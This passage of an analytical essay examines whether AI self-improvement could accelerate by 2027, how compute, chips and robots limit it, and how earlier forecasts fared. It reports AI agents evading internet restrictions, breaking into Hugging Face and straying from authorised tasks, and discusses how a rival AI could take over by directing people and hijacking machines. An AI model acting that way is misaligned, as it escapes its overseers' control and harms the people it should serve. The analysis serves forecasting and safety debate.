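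Davidson and Houlden cite Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of what a million-fold gain in software might produce. A company might start with 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts, each thinking at 30 times human speed. It would end with 30 million superintelligent ones, each thinking at 120 times human speed. Davidson and Houlden describe their model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in its exact numbers. Their 60% is best read as a judgement that a jump of several years is plausible.

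### Whether researchers can replace chips

The model so far assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research, but they also need chips for experiments. Suppose a team has ten ideas for training an AI, and testing each one takes a thousand chips for a day. More researchers could drop the worst ideas in advance, find bugs before a test starts and stop a failing run early, but they would still need the chips to find out whether the best idea works.

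Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. The table shows what happens in a standard formula if a company gets 100 times as many researchers but no more chips, and the two mattered equally at the start:

| How easily researchers replace chips | Elasticity | Research output |
|---|---|---|
| With difficulty | 0.5 | 2 times |
| Moderately | 1 | 10 times |
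| Easily | 2 | 30 times |

In the top row, even a billion researchers would not quite double the output. In that case, a self-improvement loop driven only by adding researchers would soon fade, whatever the initial value of r. In the middle row, doubling the researchers raises output by only 41%, so r would have to be above 2 for progress to accelerate.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from the records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If companies buy more chips and hire fewer people when chips get cheaper relative to salaries, chips and people are probably good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu fitted two versions of the formula to the data. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

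Nobody knows how big a useful experiment has to be. If small models are good enough for testing ideas, better software reduces the computing each experiment needs, and the same chips can run more of them. If experiments must grow along with the newest models, that gain disappears. Experiments already take up most of the chips. By one estimate, OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute in 2024 for work other than the final training of its products.

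Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could ask its research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If they said that doubling researchers alone would hardly help but doubling both would help a lot, compute would be a serious limit. Managers might guess wrong, but companies could get these answers in a week.

METR looked for such limits at Anthropic and saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, data or chips for training or experiments would hold back progress over the next 12 months. That is the best evidence so far that a shortage of compute won't stop an acceleration in 2027. But METR was not confident in the result, and its understanding of the limits changed several times during the investigation. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of these limits from the public report.

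### How strong the loop is now

People still do much of the research, so today's loop is weaker than r alone would suggest. Cunningham and colleagues work out how much AI would have to contribute for progress to sustain its own acceleration:

1. They take r to be 1. The loop then sustains itself only if doubling software efficiency also doubles research effort.
2. In past data, doubling the computing power used to train a model raised its score on Epoch AI's capabilities index by about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling software efficiency does the same.
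3. Those 4.5 points must therefore double research effort, which takes a rise of roughly 15% for each point.

They then compare this threshold with what has happened. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time there was no clear evidence that AI helped programmers. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic's staff said AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold rise in productivity over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the loop was a little over half as strong as it needed to be.

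Since the fourfold figure is probably too high, the true gap was probably larger. Repeating the calculation with the 1.4 to 2 times that technical workers reported in METR's survey gives very different answers:

| Rise in productivity over the 16 points | Rise per point | How much stronger the loop must become |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 9% | 1.8 times |
| 2 times | 4% | 3.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 2% | 7 times |

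In a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion, Naam estimated that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". The bottom row of the table falls within that range, even though his estimate sounds far more sceptical than that of Cunningham and colleagues. Much of the gap between the two estimates could therefore reflect disagreement about how much AI helps researchers rather than about how the loop works.

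Naam expects AI to improve itself more and more autonomously, but with diminishing returns. He thinks a runaway loop would need a major conceptual breakthrough. He points to OpenAI's records for the first seven months of 2026, in which, without help, AI completed only 86% of research tasks shorter than 15 minutes. He also cites an Anthropic chart in which AI worked on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none autonomously.

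These figures are good evidence that people were still needed, but weaker evidence about the strength of the self-improvement loop, because AI can greatly speed up research even as an assistant.

METR's November report makes the lowest estimates harder to defend. Under Greenblatt's formula, METR's 1.7-fold speed-up from AI corresponds to about a 2.7-fold increase in researchers' productivity, well above the 1.4 in the bottom row. Naam's estimate therefore now looks too pessimistic for Anthropic, provided METR is right that AI caused the speed-up.

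The report still doesn't show that the loop has become self-sustaining, because Anthropic kept adding people and chips, and progress would have to keep accelerating without those additions. The employees' own estimates don't clearly show it either. They tripled, from 4 times in April to 12 times in October. For that to amount to 15% a point, the models would have to have gained only about seven or eight points, and at twice the old pace of improvement they had probably gained more.

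The threshold could also be wrong. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year and r is therefore 2.1, the threshold is only about 7% a point, and the employees' spring figure of 9% would already exceed it. If r is 0.8, the threshold is 18%. In comments published by METR, Whitfill and Cunningham called their calculation "very loose" and a first draft, and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The loop is also getting stronger as models improve. By one measure from Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the models of 2025.

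### Accelerations that run out

A self-improvement loop that is strong enough to accelerate progress today can become too weak to do so next year. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent improving an algorithm to a robot picking apples. The robot quickly clears the branches it can reach, and further hours of picking add little. A more capable model is like a taller robot, so progress would come in bursts as each new model arrived.

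Some improvements also have a ceiling. If a program already uses a chip at half its maximum speed, rewriting the program can at most double its speed. Similarly, if half the cost of training a model comes from calculations that AI can make cheaper and half from a stage it can't improve, even making those calculations free would only halve the total cost. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of limited gain a "growth spurt", and think spurts are likely because AI helps more with some parts of training than with others.

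Self-improvement could also accelerate progress in only some skills. AI research mainly needs skills whose results a computer can check quickly, such as making code faster. Those skills might improve much faster, along with mathematics and other parts of programming, while AI's ability to run a business improved no faster than before. As Christiano argues, such an AI could still be dangerous. It might also discover how to learn efficiently in unfamiliar situations, which would extend the acceleration to other skills.

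### Chips, power and money to 2030

The analysis so far holds the number of chips fixed, but the actual number is growing fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3 times a year. If that continued from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030, capacity would grow about 120-fold.

Computing usually gets about 30% cheaper each year, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Even at that rate, 120 times as much capacity would cost about 28 times as much per year by the end as at the beginning. Companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year and could hardly manage this increase unless AI earned vastly more than it does now. In early 2026, the cost of renting chips rose instead of falling, by 30% in four months.

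Higher prices might mean that AI's work is becoming more valuable. Todd calculates that a chip renting for about $2 an hour can run ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5, or about 20 cents an hour each. If AI could replace an office worker, companies would pay far more than that, and AI developers would find it easier to raise money for data centres. But their experiments would also cost more to run.

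Money can't immediately buy everything a data centre needs. A shortage of processors, memory, transformers or electricity would leave the other parts idle, and power lines and chip factories take years to build. Local opposition adds to the delay. Developers in the United States cancelled at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and projects worth $85 billion over three years.

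If growth in chips slowed, part of any speed-up from AI could go into replacing that lost growth. In the figures that Cunningham and colleagues use, software efficiency grew about threefold a year and the compute used to train models four- to fivefold, which together would raise the capabilities index by roughly 17 points a year. If training compute stopped growing, software alone would add about 7 points, and AI would have to make software progress about 2.4 times as fast as before to keep models improving at the old rate. Training compute is unlikely to stop growing completely before 2030.

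Some software ideas also work only with more chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which a model's training compute limits how much software can improve it. A company that reaches this limit needs more chips before better ideas can help. Past software progress has helped large models much more than small ones, which is some evidence for a milder version. But companies may have looked for ideas that suit large models because they expected to have more chips each year. If they could no longer get more chips, researchers would have a reason to look for other ideas, though nobody knows how many they would find.

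AI could also help loosen these limits. According to Forethought, if the software loop is too weak by itself, AI that designs better chips could still cause an acceleration. If that isn't enough, AI could help build more chip factories. Forethought thinks a loop that includes all three would very likely accelerate eventually. But each step takes longer than the one before, since a company can install new software in a day but needs years to build a factory. Limits on chips are therefore a better argument against superintelligence in 2027 than in the 2030s.

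### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped parts of their work in 2026 because of safety incidents. In August, according to its post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. At the end of the month, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

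OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that the company would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. OpenAI gave no end date and said it would resume only when confident in its additional safeguards. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests. But it published the safety document for GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so at least some of the paused work had probably resumed within eight weeks.

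None of these pauses stopped AI research as a whole. Anthropic finished training three new models between July and October, and METR found that the company's pace doubled in a period that included its pause. Researchers can also keep collecting ideas while training is paused, then use them all in the next run. A two-week pause may therefore delay a milestone by less than two weeks.

### Amodei's proposals

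Amodei wants something more lasting. His first *We Must Pace the Frontier* essay, published on 12 September, proposed three steps:

- Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies.
- The companies would coordinate how fast they advance.
- Governments would cooperate internationally.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. ETV Bharat quotes McCandlish as saying that METR's investigation was separate from this commitment but showed why such evaluators are useful. OpenAI promised to match the commitment and, Mowshowitz reports, has since agreed to at least some form of embedded evaluator. The second essay sets out five things an AI law should include and lists steps Anthropic has already taken on its own.

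Evaluators can tell the public how fast a company is progressing, but slowing it down would take an agreement or a law, and either would need a way to measure progress. OpenAI has suggested log-perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, which a company can calculate before turning a raw model into a product. But the score is a poor guide to what a model can do, so a company could stay within a limit on it and still make dangerous progress.

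The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. A company that slows down alone risks losing customers and staff to competitors that don't, so a voluntary agreement may collapse after the first serious breach.

### What a slowdown does to a forecast

Short pauses like those of 2026 hardly affect the forecasts for 2027. Lifland and colleagues published theirs in November, when the pauses were already known, and assumed only no "substantial" deliberate slowdown. Another six-week pause would move a median forecast of November 2027 to around the new year.

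An agreement to go at half speed would matter far more. If it began in January 2027, a milestone that was 11 months away at full speed would take 22 months and arrive around November 2028. Any acceleration after that would also be delayed. If the agreement collapsed after six months, the companies would have lost only three months of progress and could go back to full speed.

The type of slowdown matters as well. A ban on releasing new models would let internal research continue, and might even free up chips for it. A limit on the size of training runs would slow progress more, especially if the best software ideas need large models to work. But if r is well above 1 and small experiments are enough, companies could keep improving their software within the limit, and a cap on chips would delay progress less than policymakers expected.

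## Whether a rival needs robots

AI systems that improved themselves would still depend on people to make their chips, generate their electricity and replace burnt-out transformers, even if they became far cleverer than anyone. How much this would hold back a rival depends on its goal. It might overpower governments without any robots. Running an economy takes a lot of physical work, but people could do that work. A rival would need robots to replace people only if it meant to do without them altogether.

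### Power without bodies

Presidents use their power mostly by giving orders that other people carry out. A machine without a body could achieve a takeover, as Christiano defines it, in the same way.

An AI could influence people, break into computer systems, or take control of machines that already exist. OpenAI's agents did some of this on a small scale when they broke into Hugging Face in July. There are plenty of machines to control. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that factories made about 16 million drones in 2025, a thousand times the number of humanoid robots.

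It is much less certain that this would be enough. An AI that ruled through people could lose control if enough of them stopped cooperating, because they would still run the power stations. But they would have to notice what was happening and act together, and shutting down the power stations would cut off electricity to their own homes too.

Cotra thinks an AI would need to be self-sufficient before it could drive humanity extinct and survive. Christiano would count a takeover as the end of human self-determination even if nobody died. The shortage of robots therefore protects people better against extinction than against losing control.

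### An economy that runs on human hands

In their 2026 conversation, Cotra and Lee agreed that an AI could in theory run a society by instructing people through earpieces, but disagreed on how many people it would need. Cotra suggested that an AI population might get by with a thousand unskilled workers. She was imagining millions of robots doing nearly everything and people filling the gaps, as in almost fully automated factories where someone still moves things by hand.

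Lee thought the gaps were too scattered for that. Some people have to climb telephone poles to replace cables, and others have to wriggle through crawl spaces to connect them. If a mine in Chile supplies an essential mineral, a person has to be there when the robot gets stuck. This is why he estimated tens of millions, though he admitted he didn't know the exact number.

A rough calculation shows where such a number could come from. The world has about 3.5 billion workers, so if machines did 99% of the work, the remaining 1% would still require 35 million people. A machine economy could run with fewer workers, since it wouldn't need restaurants or hairdressers.

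Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that a few hard-to-automate tasks wouldn't slow growth much. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This is a good answer to a shortage of workers, but the economy would still depend on people, and some of them would still have to get to sites such as the mine in Chile.

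The workers would also need expertise, or the AI would have to supply it. That would be hardest in chip factories, which rely on unwritten knowledge. Lee suspects that routine tasks there are already automated and that the remaining workers are there to fix machines that break down at night. Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation, pointed out that a shortage of trained workers is one of the main obstacles to building chip factories in the United States, so companies would have a strong reason to automate the remaining work.

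Collier also argued to Cotra that companies may train AI to run a chip factory but have less reason to train it for each of the thousands of minor industries that supply one. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill most of these gaps. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, but AI learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time, from training on a very broad range of text. She expects much of the remaining physical work to be automated together in the same way, which depends on finding equally broad training data for it.

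### Brains or bodies

Tens of thousands of humanoid robots already exist, but most of them do little useful work. Cotra thinks the main reason is that the AI controlling them isn't good enough, and she believes the same was true of driverless cars. If so, better AI could make use of the existing robots and the new ones that factories build every month.

Lee thinks robots' bodies are inadequate too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can move very precisely. He says dancing looks hard to people but is fairly easy for a robot, whereas picking something up without crushing it requires exactly the right force. *Why humanoid robots won't catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026), from Lee's own publication, Understanding AI, reports that a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds this summer, when the best at the previous year's event had taken more than 20. But it also quotes Karol Hausman,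 a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, as saying that picking up a Coke can may be "very, very difficult".

Lee also complains about upkeep. A human body can work for decades, but he imagines a prototype robot that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repairs after a few days. If a motor in its elbow wears out every week and the robot has to go back to the factory, hardly anyone will buy one. He suspects that similar problems and thin profits explain why Starship's sidewalk robots spread so slowly even though they worked.

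Cotra takes Waymo's driverless cars as evidence that hardware can be ready long before the AI needed to control it. Lee draws a different lesson from them, that solving the last 1% of cases and rolling out the technology can each take years.

Remote control can show whether a robot's software is what limits it. If a skilled person can do a job by steering the robot remotely but the robot's own software can't, the problem is the software. If the person can't do it either, the problem is the body or the controls. Binder points out that people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later used remote-controlled machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Tesla's humanoids served drinks at an event in 2024, apparently with people controlling them. This evidence supports Cotra for work of this kind, but not on durability, because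 a robot's joints wear out even when a person controls it.

### Brooks on the sense of touch

Rodney Brooks's September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* gives the best-known argument that robot hands will take a long time to develop. Brooks, who has spent decades building robots, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner, calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect that within decades humanoids will be able to do human manual jobs as well as people and more cheaply.

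Brooks criticizes an approach that worked in other fields, which is to collect a huge amount of data and let a neural network learn the rest. Tesla and the robotics company Figure were training their humanoids on videos of people using their hands. Brooks argues that the earlier successes relied on engineers who already knew how to capture the right data. In speech recognition, for example, engineers usually first divide the raw microphone signal into short frames and frequency bands. They use techniques from the telephone industry, which had learned what it must preserve for a listener to understand a call. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, send it somewhere and play it back.

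Recording touch would involve a lot of data. The hairless skin of one hand contains about 17,000 touch receptors, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment at Umeå University in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled with several matches and took four times as long. A video of her first attempt would show her movements but not what she felt.

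Brooks also thinks developers are teaching robots the wrong thing. A typical system learns which action to take for each set of sensor readings. People seem to follow a plan, such as grip, lift and strike, and use touch to adjust it. He therefore expected the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

Some researchers are already trying to collect better data. A group at MIT attached a robot hand to a glove. The hand sits about ten centimetres from the wearer's fingers and copies their movements. It has touch sensors, and the wearer feels some of the force on its joints. Brooks considers this a step forward but still far from capturing what a person feels.

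Others doubt that machines need a humanlike sense of touch. Collier mentions the argument that a robot could combine pressure sensors with infrared ones, much as driverless cars add radar and lidar to cameras. Binder cites the split-hook prosthesis, two rigid fingers on a cable, which amputees use to farm and weld. Brooks's own experiment partly supports this view, because the woman did light the match. A machine that took four times as long but worked day and night might still be worth having.

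Robot hands had apparently improved by December 2026. *Humanoid robots are coming*, an Economist article carried by the Hindustan Times, says the best ones match or surpass the dexterity of a human hand. But Brooks also complained that no jointed fingers were strong and durable enough for industry, and a dexterous hand may still break after a month.

Brooks is probably right that video alone won't teach robots the most delicate work. But his ten-year forecast assumes that robots must do jobs roughly as people do. Binder would attach tools directly to a robot's arm, and Lee suggests putting bigger knobs on the world's machines. Both changes would reduce the need for dexterous hands. Brooks also has a commercial interest, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots to customers who might otherwise wait for humanoids.

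### A hundred thousand years of data

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train large vision-language models. By comparison, the largest reported set of robot data covered about one year. Robots also have to learn which motor commands produced each movement, which pictures alone don't show.

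Companies mostly collect this data by having people steer robots through a task again and again. Goldberg considers two faster methods and finds problems with both:

- Simulation works well for walking and flying, but it can't yet reproduce the friction and tiny deformations involved in gripping something. An error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it.
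- YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but researchers can't accurately recover the movements of fingers in three dimensions from a flat picture.

He proposes selling robots that do one useful job and learn from what they record. Machines from Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years' worth of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages. The machines combine learned skills with conventional engineering, and people help when a machine drops something, which happens a few times an hour.

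This shortage could shrink quickly if robot numbers keep growing. If 10,000 robots each recorded useful work for eight hours a day, they would gather about 3,300 years of data annually and need 30 years to reach 100,000 years of data. If the fleet doubled every year, it would get there in about five. But the data must also be varied, because a robot would learn little about plumbing from a million hours of sorting packages.

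Robots may also need far less data than language models did. In her post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects AI that has taken over AI research to learn new skills, including operating robots, from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need. There are early hints that general intelligence helps. The Economist reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did not design for physical work, can teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge when connected to a robotic arm. Painting is an easy test, though, because a bad brushstroke doesn't break anything.

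Goldberg accepts that general-purpose robots will eventually come. His 100,000-year figure applies only if companies keep collecting data at the 2025 rate, and they have good reason to collect it faster.

### Robots at work in late 2026

Counterpoint Research (2026), a market-research firm, counted more than 22,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first half of the year, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. It expected more than 50,000 for the whole year. By the end of September the total had passed 38,000, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), a Chinese report on the firm's latest count.

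Other firms get different totals. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives 19,100 for the same half-year. Counting is difficult partly because it's unclear which robots qualify as humanoids. Unitree, one of the two largest makers, objects when its rival AgiBot counts wheeled robots with a human-like torso.

Most of these machines don't do ordinary manual work. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) gives Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of the year, from which the approximate numbers follow:

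| Use | Share of shipments | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment and performance | 33.6% | 7,400 |
| Producing data and research | 27% | 5,900 |
| Guiding people in public places | 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 12.8% | 2,800 |
| Logistics | 4.9% | 1,100 |

Industrial and commercial uses make up more than 70% of the other firm's count, but "commercial" probably includes robots that greet visitors. Counterpoint said factory and warehouse use was still at the proof-of-concept stage in the third quarter.

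About a dozen humanoid robots from Leju Robotics have loaded and moved parts for a year at ZhaoFeng Mechanical, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings. According to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*, they ran for around 1,000 hours, handled more than 60,000 parts and succeeded over 98% of the time. Each part took them 35 to 40 seconds, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker.

At that speed, 60,000 parts take only about 600 hours, so the 1,000 hours are probably the total for all the robots. Each would then have worked roughly 80 hours in a year, about two weeks of a human job. A 2% failure rate at 60 parts an hour means about one failure an hour. City News Service says the time between breakdowns has met the required standard but doesn't say what the standard is. Breakdowns may explain the short hours, but so may adjustments and idle time.

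The speed fits another maker's own figure. UBTech told the Financial Times in early 2026 that its Walker S2 was 30 to 50% as productive as a person (Jacobs, *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*). The company was aiming for 80% by 2027. A person still had to change the robot's hands when it switched tasks.

A robot's working hours matter more than its price. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that works around the clock, replacing labour that costs $30 an hour, pays for itself in six weeks. At 40% of human speed it would take about 15 weeks, which is still excellent. But if it worked at that speed for only 80 hours a year, it would take 31 years.

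The 98% success rate also applies to a familiar job. When the robots arrived, they couldn't grip the parts steadily and needed about 15,000 practice grasps to learn how. Understanding AI reports that nobody has yet built robots that can move between tasks as a human worker can, and that the best demonstrations show jobs that take a person a few minutes at most. This lack of versatility matters more for self-sufficiency than any result from a single factory, because a machine economy would constantly produce faults that no robot had seen before.

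Makers are working on durability. Reflex, a company in Brooklyn, is aiming for joints that last 20 million bends, according to Life.ru's *Дорогие и недостаточно надёжные* (2026). A joint that bent every two seconds would reach that number in 15 months of continuous work. If Reflex's joints last that long in a dusty factory, they would solve the problem in Lee's example of the elbow that fails in a week.

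The average price of a Unitree humanoid fell 72% from 2023 to 2025, to roughly $23,000. Brooks, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), doubts that this can continue for long, because a machine that lifts what people lift can't keep shrinking like a computer chip. He thinks prices might ultimately fall about fourfold. Unitree's prices have already fallen by nearly that much, but some of its popular models are the size of a child, so this doesn't refute him.

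Unitree also reported a profit of 387 million yuan for the first nine months of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). This shows that a company can make money selling humanoids, but not that buyers save money by using them, which Brooks said was more than ten years away.

### From 10,000 robots to 100 million

Cotra asked Lee whether people could extrapolate the production of robot bodies as they do for solar panels, once everyone agreed that the bodies were good enough. Lee agreed that costs fall predictably once production starts to grow, but he still worried about repairs.

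Going from 10,000 robots a year to 100 million is a 10,000-fold increase, or about 13.3 doublings. That would take about 13 years if output doubled every year, and under seven if it doubled every six months. Starting from the 50,000 that Counterpoint expected for 2026 shortens this to 11 doublings, which would end in 2037 at the slower pace or 2032 at the faster one.

Thirteen years is within the range Lee allows for this stage, so his much later median must come mostly from the time he expects a good prototype to take. Cotra's ten-year forecast requires either faster doubling or fewer robots. If 10 million robots a year were enough, production would need to double only ten times from 10,000 a year, which would take ten years at one doubling a year or five years at two.

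Denain and Rivière found that output of humanoid robots had been doubling about every six months, but they don't trust the trend because it started from a tiny number and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Output of four-legged robots, a more established product, doubles every 10 months, while output of industrial arms takes about eight years to double.

Sudden demand has made other industries grow much faster. The last column below applies each industry's faster rate to the robot example:

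| Industry | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Time from 10,000 to 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 9 years |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 6 years |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 14 years |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1 time | 4.65 times | 6 years |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 33 years |
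| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1 time | 1.7 times | 17 years |

There are therefore precedents for growth as fast as the six-year climb, but none lasted as long. Four years of growth at the American tank rate would multiply output about 400-fold, while the example requires a 10,000-fold increase. The wartime comparison is also weaker because governments at war can order car factories to switch to other products.

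Factories and parts would limit robot production in the early years. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into a slow, strong one. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, and the current supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if it all went to them.

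Denain and Rivière then imagine that robots become very useful at the end of 2027. They think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year three years later, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. Market researchers who don't assume such a breakthrough expect far fewer. IDC (2026) forecasts 510,000 in 2030, which means doubling about every 14 months from 2026. If that growth continued, the number would reach 100 million a year around 2039.

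All these figures are for output, but the size of the fleet also depends on how long robots last, so Lee's point about durability matters for scale too. A fleet of 100 million needs 20 million replacements a year if each robot lasts five years. If each lasts only one year, factories making 100 million a year can only replace the robots that wear out.

### An industrial explosion

Denain and Rivière assume that human engineers and workers run the expansion. If AI could do that work and robots could build robots, growth might accelerate. Forethought calls this an industrial explosion.

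Binder uses US government tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, to estimate how fast physical output could grow if robots did the work. Today people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and much of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would be pointless because nobody could staff them. If factories could make their own workers, owners could put nearly all their output into more factories and robots. Binder calculates that physical output would then double about every year with the production methods of 2017, or every 20 months if people consumed half of it. The doubling time is still well under two years after allowing for construction time.

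The beginning would be slower, because the economy has few robots and too few of the machines that make them. In Binder's simulation, electricity generation takes about four years to double and then two years to double again. Robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

Binder's calculation also partly answers Lee. He finds that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips hardly changes the growth rate. A robot that lasts a tenth as long costs about ten times as much per hour of work, so growth could continue even if robots lasted months instead of years, though perhaps not if they lasted only a week.

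The weakest step in Binder's argument is the assumption that an AI able to do every remote job can also operate a robot. His reason is that remote jobs already demand spatial reasoning and quick control. Brooks would reply that no remote job teaches an AI what a slipping match feels like. Binder's forecast also starts from the point when AI can do all remote work, which he says current systems aren't close to doing. His yearly doubling is therefore best read as an estimate of how fast a machine economy could grow once it existed, not of when it will begin.

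AI could also shorten the earlier stages, by designing better hands or finding faults before a factory opens. Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics laboratory Pantograph, told The Economist that a robot could be assembling other robots like itself in less than two years. But assembly is only the last step, and the robot would still depend on other people's factories for gears, motors and chips.

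### Machines that copy themselves

Cotra sees partly biological machines as a possible shortcut. They might use energy more efficiently than metal robots, and they wouldn't need conventional factories. She imagines a superintelligence in a data centre developing them by directing people and robots in laboratory research.

A machine that could copy itself once a week would need only about three months for 13.3 doublings. But nobody has built one, and nobody knows how long the research would take, even for a superintelligence. Experiments with living material take time no matter how clever the experimenter is, and people would have to carry out at least the first ones.

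Cotra doesn't think anyone can put the probability of this route very low, but Lee expects such discoveries to come more slowly. This part of their disagreement depends on how much intelligence alone can speed up discovery. Evidence about humanoids can't settle that, and people will learn little about it before much more capable AI exists.

### What to watch until 2029

Lee's main warning sign is still a surge in cheap, reliable humanoids. If robotics advances quickly but mostly through machines bolted to the floor, he will take that as a sign that people remain essential, because someone still has to carry parts and make repairs. Cotra would count any automation of mines, power plants and chip factories as a warning sign. She would forecast a later date if general-purpose robots stopped improving.

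Several of the figures from 2026 make useful starting points:

- **Where robots go.** Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* forecast that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72% of humanoids in 2027. In the first half of 2026, manufacturing and logistics took about 18%. If most new robots still dance or greet visitors in 2028, rising shipments will be poor evidence for Cotra.
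- **How long they work.** A humanoid that works 4,000 hours a year without a major repair would answer much of Lee's objection. At ZhaoFeng the figure was probably about 80.
- **How fast they work.** Leju wants to cut its loading time from 35 to 40 seconds to 15. Reaching that by 2028 would favour Cotra, especially if the robots also needed less practice with new parts.
- **What they can do without practice.** Testers could take a robot to a workshop it has never seen and give it fifty ordinary jobs, including repairs. A success rate above 90% would be stronger evidence than any number of backflips.

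Cotra would most like someone to map the whole system that keeps AI running and count the people it needs. She guesses that the number today is in the tens of millions. A drop to a few million by 2029 would support her forecast, even if humanoid robots played no part in it.

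## How earlier forecasts turned out

People have been predicting when machines will match human intelligence since the 1950s, and many of the predicted dates have passed. The record of those predictions helps us judge how much to trust new ones.

### Dates that have come due

In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". By 1985 they could do very little of that work. In the late 1950s Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, almost forty years after that prediction. I. J. Good forecast an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but none was built.

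Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the next generation's best-known forecast in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*: "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." The thirty years ended in 2023. But Vinge also said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, and that range has not yet ended.

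Since 1999, the inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted that AI will match human intelligence by 2029. This looked extreme at first, but many forecasters now expect something similar at about that time. If he turns out to be right, it will be partly by chance, because people have predicted so many different years that one of them was bound to be close.

### Moravec's calculation

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to calculate the date. Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* gives his reasoning as it stood in 2008:

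1. The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, watches about a million small patches of the image. In each patch it detects an edge or a movement about ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
2. A good robot-vision program needs at least 100 computer instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second.
3. The brain weighs 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing tissue. If every gram of nerve tissue does the same amount of computing, the brain is equivalent to 75 trillion instructions a second, which Moravec rounded up to 100 trillion.
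4. A home computer in 2008 managed about 10 billion, so computers had to become 10,000 times faster.

That is about 13 doublings. Computing power per dollar had doubled every year in the 1990s and every 18 months in the 1980s, so the gap would close in 13 years at the faster pace and 20 at the slower one. Moravec allowed 20 or 30 years. Along the way, he expected robots to climb a ladder of animal minds:

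| Robot | Instructions per second | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
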